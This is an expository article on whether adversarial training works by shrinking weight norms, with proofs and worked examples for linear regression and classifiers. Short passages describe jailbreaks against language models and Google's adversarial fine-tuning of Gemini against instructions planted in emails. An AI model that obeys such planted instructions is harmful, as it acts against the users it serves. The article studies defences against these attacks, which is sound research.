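# Adversarial Training and Norm Shrinkage, from Linear Models to Large Language Models

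## The question and what a norm-shrinkage explanation predicts

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Developers look for the small changes to each input that most increase the model's error, then train the model on the changed inputs. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. Developers now use versions of it on large language models so that cleverly written prompts are less likely to draw out harmful answers.

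A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training it against the worst-case change to its inputs penalizes large weights, as statistical methods such as ridge regression and the lasso already did. The equivalence between adversarial training and weight shrinkage is exact for the loss of a linear model, but whether the two methods arrive at the same weights depends on the data and on how large a change the attacker may make. Nobody has established that weight shrinkage explains how adversarial training makes language models robust.

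### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. With the attacker's changes limited to a radius $\varepsilon$, the problem becomes

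$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\Delta x\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\Delta x,\,y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the model fixed and finds the change $\Delta x$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at those worst points. The correct answer stays the same throughout, so a picture of a 3 with altered pixels still counts as a 3.

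In a deep network the inner problem has no exact solution, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the input back inside the permitted radius if the step took it outside, and repeats. For a linear model, one can solve the inner problem exactly by hand, which is why the linear case has theorems.

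Adversarial training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and attacked it by shifting every pixel up or down by a quarter of the brightness range. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A similar but larger network misclassified 17.9% after adversarial training. Norm shrinkage is one candidate explanation for such a drop.

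### Norms, dual norms and charges on weights

Limiting the size of a change requires a way to measure size, and a norm is one. For the vector $w=(3,-4)$, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values, $3+4=7$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value, 4.

These three norms limit an attacker differently. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 on an image lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1 at once. An $\ell_1$ limit of 0.1 allows a total change of up to 0.1, whether in one pixel or spread over many. The $\ell_2$ limit falls in between.

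Now let $w=(3,-4)$ be the weights of a linear model with two inputs. A change $\Delta x$ moves the output by $3\Delta x_1-4\Delta x_2$, and the attacker's best move depends on the budget:

| Limit on the change | Worst change of size 0.1 | Shift in output | Norm of the weights behind the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | $\ell_1$, which is 7 |
| $\ell_2$ | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | $\ell_2$, which is 5 |
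| $\ell_1$ | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | $\ell_\infty$, which is 4 |

The norm in the last column is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. It is defined as $\|w\|_*=\sup_{\|x\|\le 1}|w^\top x|$, the largest change in the output when the input moves by at most one unit. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is dual to itself. The worst shift is always the radius times the dual norm of the weights.

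With many inputs, the shift can be large even when each input changes very little. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by $\varepsilon mn$. If a thousand inputs have weights of about 0.01 and each input changes by 0.1, the output can shift by about 1, although each input contributes only about 0.001.

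Penalised regression attacks the size of the weights directly. With $\beta$ for the weights, as is usual in regression, ridge regression and the lasso minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1 .$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly large weights are penalised. Ridge regression pulls all the weights towards zero, while the lasso tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The usual counterpart in neural networks is weight decay, which, like ridge regression and the lasso, involves no attacker. At each training step the optimiser also multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as a squared $\ell_2$ penalty.

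Adversarial training resembles regularized regression. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker exploits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, which the lasso penalizes, and an $\ell_2$ attacker exploits the $\ell_2$ norm, which ridge regression penalizes.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial fine-tuning

Attacks on language models are less geometric. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes attacks that insert or swap individual tokens (the word fragments a model reads), often by adding a string to the end of a harmful request, from attacks in which a person or another model rewrites the whole request. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a language model further, after its main training, on attacked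 prompts with a safe response as the correct answer. Searching for attacks in text is slow because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Continuous adversarial training avoids this search by perturbing embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, where gradients work as they do on images. Researchers are still developing this approach. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a scheme that gives more weight to harder adversarial examples.

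### What "reduces to" can mean

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) states that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training "essentially acts as a regularizer" on the dual norm of the weights. A regulariser is anything, such as a penalty, that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Such descriptions of adversarial training are common and mostly harmless, but they combine three claims that need different evidence.

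For a linear model, the adversarial loss differs from the losses of ridge regression and the lasso. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the adversarial loss in regression has an exact formula with no attacker in it, in which the radius times the dual norm of the weights is added to each absolute error before squaring. Ridge regression and the lasso instead add their penalty as a separate term, outside the squared errors. Small changes to the attacker also change the loss. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with one budget shared among all the training examples produces the square-root lasso, which uses the square root of the mean squared error. If the attacker has a separate budget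 for each example, the result is adversarial training.

A weaker claim is that the two methods return the same weights. This can hold even when their losses differ, because different functions can have the same minimizer. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies adversarial least squares on Gaussian data and finds that, when training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. The methods match in only a limited sense, though, because the ridge penalty isn't chosen in advance. It emerges from training as the solution of an equation that involves both the data and the radius.

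The remaining claim is causal, that the model is robust because its weights are small. In linear regression this is close to a tautology, since the dual norm of the weights is by definition the model's sensitivity to the attacker. A model with all its weights at zero is perfectly robust, but it is useless for prediction. The claim is less obvious for classifiers. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, observe that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number does not change its decision boundary. This also holds for a simple deep network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero), provided that it has no bias terms or normalisation layers. Halving every weight in a ten-layer network of this kind shrinks its outputs by a factor of 1,024, but every prediction stays the same and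 every adversarial example still works. Small weights can therefore make a classifier robust only if they change which boundary it learns, or if they are small relative to its margin, which is the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.

Only the causal claim is very informative about language models. No known formula removes the attacker from the loss of a full-scale transformer, the kind of network these models use, so we can't rely on two losses being equal. Fu and Wang say the mechanism behind continuous adversarial training was unknown before their work, and they prove their theorem for a simplified linear transformer.

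### Three predictions

If small weights are the reason for the robustness, three things should follow.

1. Adversarial training makes the weights smaller.
2. Shrinking the weights by other means, such as weight decay, gives similar robustness.
3. The robustness covers the kind of perturbation whose dual norm the training penalised, and little else.

Proofs can settle all three for linear models. Everywhere else they are matters for experiment.

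To test whether adversarial training shrinks weights, one can train two copies of a network, one with the attacker and one without, and compare their norms. For a fine-tuned language model, the natural comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on the same data without attacks. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that image classifiers had larger weight norms after adversarial training than after standard training, across several networks of one family and on two sets of small photographs. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares four other designs and finds that layer norms are comparable or larger in the robust versions. These results contradict the simple claim that robust networks have smaller weights, but because of the rescaling problem, raw norms cannot refute every form of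 the explanation. The weights could still have shrunk relative to the margin, and checking that requires measuring the margin too.

The prediction about weight decay is the more telling test because it calls for an intervention, which is to shrink a model's weights without adversarial training and then attack it. The comparison has to hold accuracy on clean inputs roughly constant, since a penalty heavy enough to ruin a model will also make it insensitive to perturbations. Early results conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues put an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer of an MNIST network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients brought no regularisation benefit. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports that a small network on the same digits took larger perturbations to fool when trained with weight decay of 0.1 instead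 of 0.0001. A clear failure of weight decay to improve robustness would seriously weaken the explanation, but a success would be less conclusive, because weight decay and adversarial training could produce similar robustness in different ways.

Testing the prediction about the kind of perturbation requires attacks that were not used in training. The linear account implies a narrow defence. For example, the weight vectors $(3,-4)$ and $(7,0)$ both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 7, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can do equal harm to either, and a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm treats them the same. But an attacker who can change only one input, by one unit, can move the output of the first by 4 and that of the second by 7. Some protection carries over, because the $\ell_1$ norm is never smaller than the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a cap on it also caps them, though the cap can be very loose. Galloway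 and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s under $\ell_\infty$ attack, and it classified about 71% of the attacked images correctly. When they switched on a handful of pixels where the weights were most extreme, it did no better than chance. A classifier with no defence withstood the few-pixel attack but failed against the $\ell_\infty$ one.

Norm shrinkage by itself gives no reason to expect continuous adversarial training to protect language models much against jailbreaks that rewrite the whole prompt. The training guards against small movements of embeddings, usually in the $\ell_2$ norm, and rewriting a whole prompt is not a small movement in any norm. NIST gives the example of a forbidden word drawn in ASCII art, which means the same as the plain word but looks nothing like it as a string of characters. Yet Fu and Wang report that continuous adversarial training defends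 against whole-prompt rewriting as well as token-level attacks.

A rival explanation is that the model learns a behaviour. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google adversarially fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to resist malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. The training data paired each attacked conversation with a response that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. Afterwards, the model often identified the planted instructions and disregarded them. A model can learn this behaviour whether its weights grow or shrink, and attack success rates alone are not enough to distinguish it from a general loss of sensitivity. Distinguishing them requires measuring the model's weights, how steeply its outputs respond to small changes in the embeddings, and whatever internal signal leads it to refuse.

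## Proofs for linear regression

For linear regression, algebra can remove the attacker from the training problem. The resulting objective contains the dual norm of the weights, as the norm-shrinkage explanation requires, but multiplied by the model's errors. Because of this, adversarial training at some radii doesn't shrink the weights at all.

### The worst-case squared error

For one training example with input $x$, answer $y$ and fixed weights $\beta$, the error before the attack is $e=y-x^\top\beta$. The attacker adds a change $\Delta x$ of size at most $\delta$ to the input, and the error becomes $e-\Delta x^\top\beta$. The attack affects the error only through the shift in the output, $r=\Delta x^\top\beta$, which is a single number however many coordinates $x$ has.

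By the definition of the dual norm, the attacker can push $r$ as far as $\delta\|\beta\|_*$ in either direction and no further. Smaller changes give every shift in between, so the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{|r|\le\delta\|\beta\|_*}(e-r)^2 .$$

The maximum lies at whichever end of the interval pushes the prediction further from the answer. If the model predicts too low, the attacker lowers the prediction by $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, and if it predicts too high, the attacker raises it by the same amount. Either way the error grows in size from $|e|$ to $|e|+\delta\|\beta\|_*$. Averaging the squares over $n$ training examples gives the adversarial loss:

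$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(|y_i-x_i^\top\beta|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\right)^2 .$$

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves this for every $\ell_p$ attacker. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to any norm, to other convex losses (including those for classification), and to the infinite-dimensional spaces that kernel methods use. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so a standard solver can find the best weights without simulating attacks.

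### Why the result is not ridge regression

Multiplying out the square separates the loss into three parts:

$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}(\beta)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2}_{\text{mean squared error}}+\;2\delta\|\beta\|_*\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|}_{\text{mean absolute error}}+\;\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

Without the middle term, training against an $\ell_2$ attacker would be ridge regression with $\lambda=\delta^2$. The middle term adds a penalty on the weights that grows with the model's errors, so no constant $\lambda$ can reproduce it.

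The middle term also changes what happens near a perfect fit. Suppose the model fits an example exactly and we let it miss by a small amount $t$ so that the weights can shrink. Under ridge regression, the miss adds $t^2$ to the loss, while the smaller weights reduce the penalty by an amount proportional to $t$. For small $t$ the reduction is larger, so giving up a little accuracy always lowers the total. Under adversarial training, the miss also adds an amount proportional to $t$, so the total may not fall.

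Ribeiro and Schön show that the expected squared error under attack always lies between one and two times $R+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, where $R$ is the expected squared error without an attacker. A trained model's ordinary error and norm are therefore enough to estimate its error under attack to within a factor of two. The bound doesn't determine which weights training will produce, because two losses can stay within a factor of two of each other everywhere and still have their minima in different places.

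### Two examples with one weight

A model with a single weight $\beta$ and no intercept can be solved by hand. Suppose it has two training examples, both with $x=1$, and with answers $y=1$ and $y=3$. Ordinary least squares sets $\beta$ to 2, the average of the answers. With only one weight, every norm is $|\beta|$, so the attacker's choice of norm doesn't affect the result.

For $\beta$ between 1 and 3, the model predicts too high for the lower answer and too low for the higher one. The adversarial loss there is

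$$\tfrac12\left[\big((1+\delta)\beta-1\big)^2+\big(3-(1-\delta)\beta\big)^2\right],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{2-\delta}{1+\delta^2}.$$

This falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1 at $\delta=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$, where the formula stops applying. Below $\beta=1$ the model predicts too low for both examples, and the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\left[\big(1-(1-\delta)\beta\big)^2+\big(3-(1-\delta)\beta\big)^2\right].$$

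As long as $\delta$ is below 1, lowering $\beta$ below 1 increases the loss. The best $\beta$ therefore stays at 1, where the model fits the lower answer exactly, as $\delta$ grows from 0.618 to 1. At $\delta=1$, every $\beta$ from 0 to 1 gives the same loss, and for any larger $\delta$ the best $\beta$ is 0.

Ridge regression on the same data gives $2/(1+\lambda)$, a smooth curve that never reaches zero. The table sets $\lambda=\delta^2$, which would be the correct value without the middle term.

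| Radius $\delta$ | Weight from adversarial training | Weight from ridge regression, $\lambda=\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.618 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.82 |

In this example, ridge regression can match the adversarial solution up to $\delta=1$ if $\lambda$ is chosen separately for each radius. The matching value is $\delta(1+2\delta)/(2-\delta)$ up to $\delta=0.618$ and then exactly 1 up to $\delta=1$, beyond which it would have to be infinite. This match is weak evidence of equivalence, because with a single weight the ridge solutions take every value between 0 and 2. With several weights, the ridge solutions form only a curve in the space of possible weights, and the adversarial solution can lie off that curve.

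An even smaller case is a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The loss is $(|1-\beta|+\delta|\beta|)^2$, and for $\beta$ between 0 and 1 the expression in parentheses equals $1-(1-\delta)\beta$. For any radius $\delta<1$, the best weight is therefore 1, the same as in ordinary least squares. For $\delta>1$, the best weight is 0. Ridge regression instead gives $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1 for any $\lambda>0$. At $\delta=0.9$, an attacker can reduce this model's output from 1 to 0.1, but adversarial training still leaves the weight at 1, contrary to the prediction that it makes weights smaller.

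### Small radii and the minimum-norm interpolator

The single example is a special case of a theorem about models with more weights than training examples. If no example's input is a linear combination of the others' (so the data matrix $X$ has full row rank), infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Each has zero error on every example, so its adversarial loss is $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$. The perfect fit with the lowest adversarial loss is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. The remaining question is whether some imperfect fit has a lower loss.

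Ribeiro and colleagues prove that none does for radii up to a threshold $\bar\delta$, and that above the threshold the minimum-norm interpolator is no longer a solution. The threshold is

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad\text{where }\hat\alpha\text{ maximises }\alpha^\top y\text{ subject to }\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1 .$$

The vector $\hat\alpha$ has one entry per training example. Entry $\hat\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as the answer $y_i$ changes, so it measures how much weight the model needs to fit that example. If the model misses $y_i$ by a small amount $t$ in the direction that lowers the norm, the norm falls by about $|\hat\alpha_i|t$. The miss adds about $2\delta\|\beta\|_*\,t/n$ to the middle term of the loss, and the smaller norm subtracts about $2\delta^2\|\beta\|_*|\hat\alpha_i|\,t$ from the last term. The miss therefore lowers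 the loss only when $\delta|\hat\alpha_i|$ exceeds $1/n$, and as the radius grows this happens first for the example with the largest $|\hat\alpha_i|$. In the single-example case, $\hat\alpha=1$ and $n=1$, so the threshold is 1, which matches the direct calculation.

Below the threshold, increasing the radius does not change the weights. Ridge regression and the lasso, by contrast, approach an interpolator only as their penalty goes to zero.

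The usual formula for least squares with more weights than training examples, the pseudo-inverse, already returns the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. By the theorem, training against a weak $\ell_2$ attacker gives the same weights. This complicates the norm-shrinkage explanation, because the model's robustness still depends on its norm, but adversarial training didn't make that norm small. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker generally changes the weights, because it selects the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm instead.

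The theorem also depends on the rank condition. The two-example model above can't fit both answers with one weight, so it has no interpolator. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and even the smallest radius shrinks the weight.

The earlier *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had shown that a threshold exists but had not located it exactly. The later formula makes the prediction testable. Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 training examples with 200 Gaussian features and fitted them with ridge regression, the lasso and both kinds of adversarial training, over a range of penalties and radii. The training errors of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually as the penalty shrank, whereas the error under adversarial training fell abruptly to zero when the radius shrank to $\bar\delta$. The 2022 paper reports the same sudden drop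 on real data, in a model trained on 252 wheat plants to predict a trait from 16,000 genetic markers.

The case of a single example shows why the jump occurs. The square root of its loss, $|1-\beta|+\delta|\beta|$, is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with corners at $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$. Changing the radius changes the slopes, and when the slope between the corners goes from negative to positive, the minimum jumps from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=0$.

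Interpolation isn't always good for prediction. In the wheat data with only 1,000 markers, the lasso and $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training, each with its best setting, predicted new plants much better than the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. With more markers, the three methods predicted about equally well. In the simulations with 60 examples, the threshold rose as Ribeiro and colleagues added features, so the interpolator was the solution for a wider range of attackers.

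### Large radii and the zero solution

At the other extreme, a sufficiently strong attacker makes every nonzero model worse than no model. Starting from $\beta=0$, introducing a small weight vector $\beta$ lowers the loss by about $\tfrac2n y^\top X\beta$, because the predictions improve. It also raises the loss by about $\tfrac{2\delta}{n}\|y\|_1\|\beta\|_*$, because the attacker now has something to exploit. The largest possible ratio of $y^\top X\beta$ to $\|\beta\|_*$ is $\|X^\top y\|$, measured in the attacker's own norm. Zero is therefore a solution exactly when

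$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1},$$

which is a result of Ribeiro and colleagues. For the two-example model the right-hand side is $4/4=1$, and for the single example it is $1/1=1$, matching the drops found by hand. In the single-example case it also equals the interpolation threshold, which leaves no room in between for gradual shrinkage.

The lasso also sets every weight to zero once its penalty is large enough, but ridge regression never does unless the least-squares weights are zero. Training against an $\ell_2$ attacker therefore differs from ridge regression at small radii when there are more weights than examples, and at large radii in general.

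### When the solution matches the lasso or ridge regression

Between the extremes, everything depends on the mean absolute error in the middle term. If it stayed constant as the weights changed, the rest of the loss would be an ordinary penalty on the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which this happens:

- every answer is non-negative;
- every feature averages zero over the training data;
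- the weights are small enough that $\|\hat\beta\|_*\|x_i\|\le y_i$ for every example.

Under the last condition no prediction is larger than the answer it is meant to match, so every error is positive or zero and taking absolute values changes nothing. The errors then add up to $\sum_i y_i-(\sum_i x_i)^\top\beta$. Since the features average zero, the part that depends on $\beta$ vanishes, and the mean absolute error is fixed at the average answer $\bar y$. The loss becomes

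$$\frac1n\sum_i(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+2\delta\bar y\,\|\beta\|_*+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The penalty now depends only on the norm and increases with it, so the solution has the smallest squared error of all weight vectors whose norm is no larger than its own. Lasso solutions have this property for the $\ell_1$ norm and ridge solutions for the $\ell_2$ norm. Under these conditions, every solution is therefore a lasso solution for some $\lambda$ if the attacker is $\ell_\infty$, and a ridge solution for some $\lambda$ if the attacker is $\ell_2$. There is no general formula for $\lambda$ in terms of the radius.

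These conditions are narrow, because subtracting the average from the answers or fitting an intercept produces errors of both signs, and the argument then no longer applies. The appendix of the same paper gives a more general condition that allows mixed signs. It requires that no error be exactly zero and that each feature have the same total over the examples with positive errors as over those with negative errors.

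Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this balance holds approximately in large samples whenever the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Their argument assumes that the sign of each error is unrelated to the input, which is doubtful because the errors of a model with shrunken weights depend on the input. For Gaussian data, the same conclusion can be reached without this assumption. If the inputs and noise are Gaussian with mean zero, the errors of any linear model are too, so their mean absolute value is about 0.8 times their root mean square. With many more examples than weights, the adversarial loss then depends only on the mean squared error and the dual norm, and increases with both. The solution must again have the smallest squared error for its norm, which makes it a lasso or ridge solution. Sabelli's result that adversarial least squares on Gaussian data leads to a ridge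 problem is consistent with this.

The best-known real-data comparison uses records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted each of the ten weights as the penalty or the radius varied. The curves for the lasso and for $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training were almost indistinguishable, and both methods set many weights to exactly zero. The data have positive answers and normalised features, so the theorem covers part of the range, but the curves stayed close outside it too. Ridge regression and $\ell_2$-adversarial training also gave similar curves, except that the ridge weights decayed slowly towards zero, while the adversarial weights all collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3.

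This setting, with 442 patients and ten weights, favors the equivalence. The methods differ visibly in the unfavorable simulated setting, which has 60 examples and 200 features.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

The middle term has a practical advantage. Suppose the answers follow a true linear rule plus noise, $y=X\beta^\star+\varepsilon$. The lasso's guarantee on prediction error requires a penalty above $3\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty/n$. This threshold doubles when the noise doubles, so choosing the penalty requires knowing how large the noise is.

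For $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds whenever the radius exceeds

$$\delta^\star=\frac{3\,\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty}{\|\varepsilon\|_1}.$$

Doubling the noise doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, so the required radius stays the same. The radius does not need to grow because the middle term of the expanded loss multiplies the norm by the mean absolute error, so noisier data, which produce larger errors, automatically increase the penalty. For Gaussian noise and bounded features, a radius proportional to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ is enough with high probability at any noise level, where $p$ is the number of features. The resulting bound on the prediction error on the training inputs is of the same order as the lasso's.

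In practice nobody observes $\varepsilon$, so Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with random Gaussian numbers to compute a radius for the wheat data. The resulting model did about as well as a lasso with a penalty tuned by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on four fifths of the data and checks it on the rest.

This guarantee is not a reason to use very small radii. With enough data in the Gaussian-noise setting, $\delta^\star$ must be larger than the interpolation threshold $\bar\delta$, because a model that interpolates has fitted all of the noise.

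### Robust least squares and the square-root lasso

The link between worst-case data and penalties on weights is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) sought the weights that minimise the worst-case error when the data are uncertain within known bounds. They showed that their method can be interpreted as Tikhonov regularisation (ridge regression) and gives a principled way to set the penalty. In the simplest version, the attacker may change the whole table of inputs, as long as the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most $\delta$. The worst-case length of the error vector is then $\|y-X\beta\|_2+\delta\|\beta\|_2$.

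Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, obtained the $\ell_1$ norm by limiting the attacker differently. Each column of the table holds one feature's values across all the examples, and their attacker may change each column by up to $\delta$ in $\ell_2$ length. Changing column $j$ by a vector $\zeta_j$ changes the error vector by $-\beta_j\zeta_j$, so by the triangle inequality the error vector can grow by at most $\delta\sum_j|\beta_j|$. The attacker achieves this by pointing every column's change along the error vector, with the sign that makes the error longer. The worst case is therefore exactly

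$$\|y-X\beta\|_2+\delta\|\beta\|_1 ,$$

the square-root lasso, which has the same solutions as the lasso up to a change in the penalty. The theorem has since become textbook material, for instance in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

Adversarial training limits the rows of the table instead, which gives the attacker a separate budget for each example. Under a limit on columns, the worst attack changes each example in proportion to its error, so most of the budget goes to the examples with the largest errors, and those the model fits exactly don't change. Under a limit on rows, the attacker can't shift budget between examples, which is why each absolute error appears separately in the adversarial loss. The square root of the adversarial loss equals the loss under a column limit, the root mean squared error plus $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, when all the errors are equally large or the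 weights are zero, and is smaller otherwise.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out which combinations of attacker and error measure give an exact penalty. The cases that matter here are these:

| What the attacker may change | Measure of error | Exact equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table, by $\delta$ in total | $\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2$ | add $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_2$ |
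| Each feature, by $\delta$ in $\ell_2$ length | $\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2$ | add $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ |
| Each example, by $\delta$ | sum of absolute errors | add $n\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ |
| Each example, by $\delta$ | largest absolute error | add $\delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ |
| Each example, by $\delta$ | $\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2$ | no additive penalty |

The bottom row is adversarial training with squared error, since the same weights minimise the length of the error vector and its square. The two rows above it have the same attacker but measure error differently, and in both the penalty is a separate term added to the error. With absolute errors, for example, summing $|e_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*$ over the $n$ examples adds $n\delta\|\beta\|_*$ to the total.

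Bertsimas and Copenhaver also prove that, where the equivalence fails, the robust problem and the corresponding penalised problem may have no solution in common, whatever the radius and penalty. So the close match on the diabetes data depends on that data set and might not hold on another.

### A small $\ell_2$ norm under an $\ell_\infty$ attack

Everything so far assumes that the attacker at test time uses the same norm as the attacker in training. If not, the relevant quantity is the dual norm for the test attacker, and training may not have kept that norm small. For $p$ weights,

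$$\|\beta\|_2\le\|\beta\|_1\le\sqrt p\,\|\beta\|_2 .$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\delta$ shifts the output by $\delta\|\beta\|_1$, which can be up to $\sqrt p$ times the shift from an $\ell_2$ attack of the same size. The ratio is $\sqrt p$ when all the weights have the same magnitude and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, an $\ell_\infty$ attack raises the root mean squared error by at most $\sqrt p\,\delta\|\hat\beta\|_2$.

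Ribeiro and Schön describe a case in which the damage does grow this fast. The answer $y$ has mean zero and variance one, and each of the $p$ features equals $y/\sqrt p$ plus independent noise of variance $1/p$. A model that gives every feature the weight $1/\sqrt p$ averages out the noise, so its mean squared error is only $1/p$. Its $\ell_2$ norm is 1 however many features there are, but its $\ell_1$ norm is $\sqrt p$. Adding features therefore makes the model more accurate but also more vulnerable to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With 10,000 features, the mean squared error is 0.0001. An $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.01 can shift the output by only 0.01, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same size can shift it by 1, which is one standard deviation of $y$.

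Some of that fragility comes from the choice of scale. With 10,000 features, the typical feature value in this example is about 0.014, so a change of 0.01 to every feature is large by comparison. Ribeiro and Schön point out that the most extreme results occur when the $\ell_2$ length of the inputs and the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget both stay constant as features are added. In simulations where they instead kept the typical size of the largest feature constant, the error under $\ell_\infty$ attack stayed roughly level as the number of features grew.

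They also tested whether shrinking the weights would help under the unfavourable scaling, using 100 training examples whose many features were noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Ridge regression didn't solve the problem because the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights kept growing with the number of features, however strong the penalty. Training against an $\ell_2$ attacker did no better at small radii, and at large radii it returned the zero model. The lasso and $\ell_\infty$-adversarial training both stopped the error under $\ell_\infty$ attack from growing indefinitely. In linear regression, a penalty with no attacker can therefore give much the same protection as adversarial training if it penalises the right norm. Weight decay penalises the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the wrong one for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker.

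## Proofs for linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as linear regression does, but it predicts the class from the sign alone, so the size of the weights no longer determines how robust the model is. As in regression, the worst-case attack can be worked out algebraically, which leaves a training problem that has no attacker and includes the dual norm of the weights.

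### The worst-case loss

A linear classifier predicts the label $y\in\{+1,-1\}$ of an input $x$ from the sign of $w^\top x$. The product $y\,w^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Training minimises a loss $\ell$ that falls as the margin grows. Logistic regression uses $\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

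An attacker who adds $\Delta x$ to the input changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\Delta x$. Since a smaller margin always means a larger loss, the worst attack lowers the margin as far as the radius allows, which is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ by the definition of the dual norm. Therefore

$$\max_{\|\Delta x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(y\,w^\top(x+\Delta x)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

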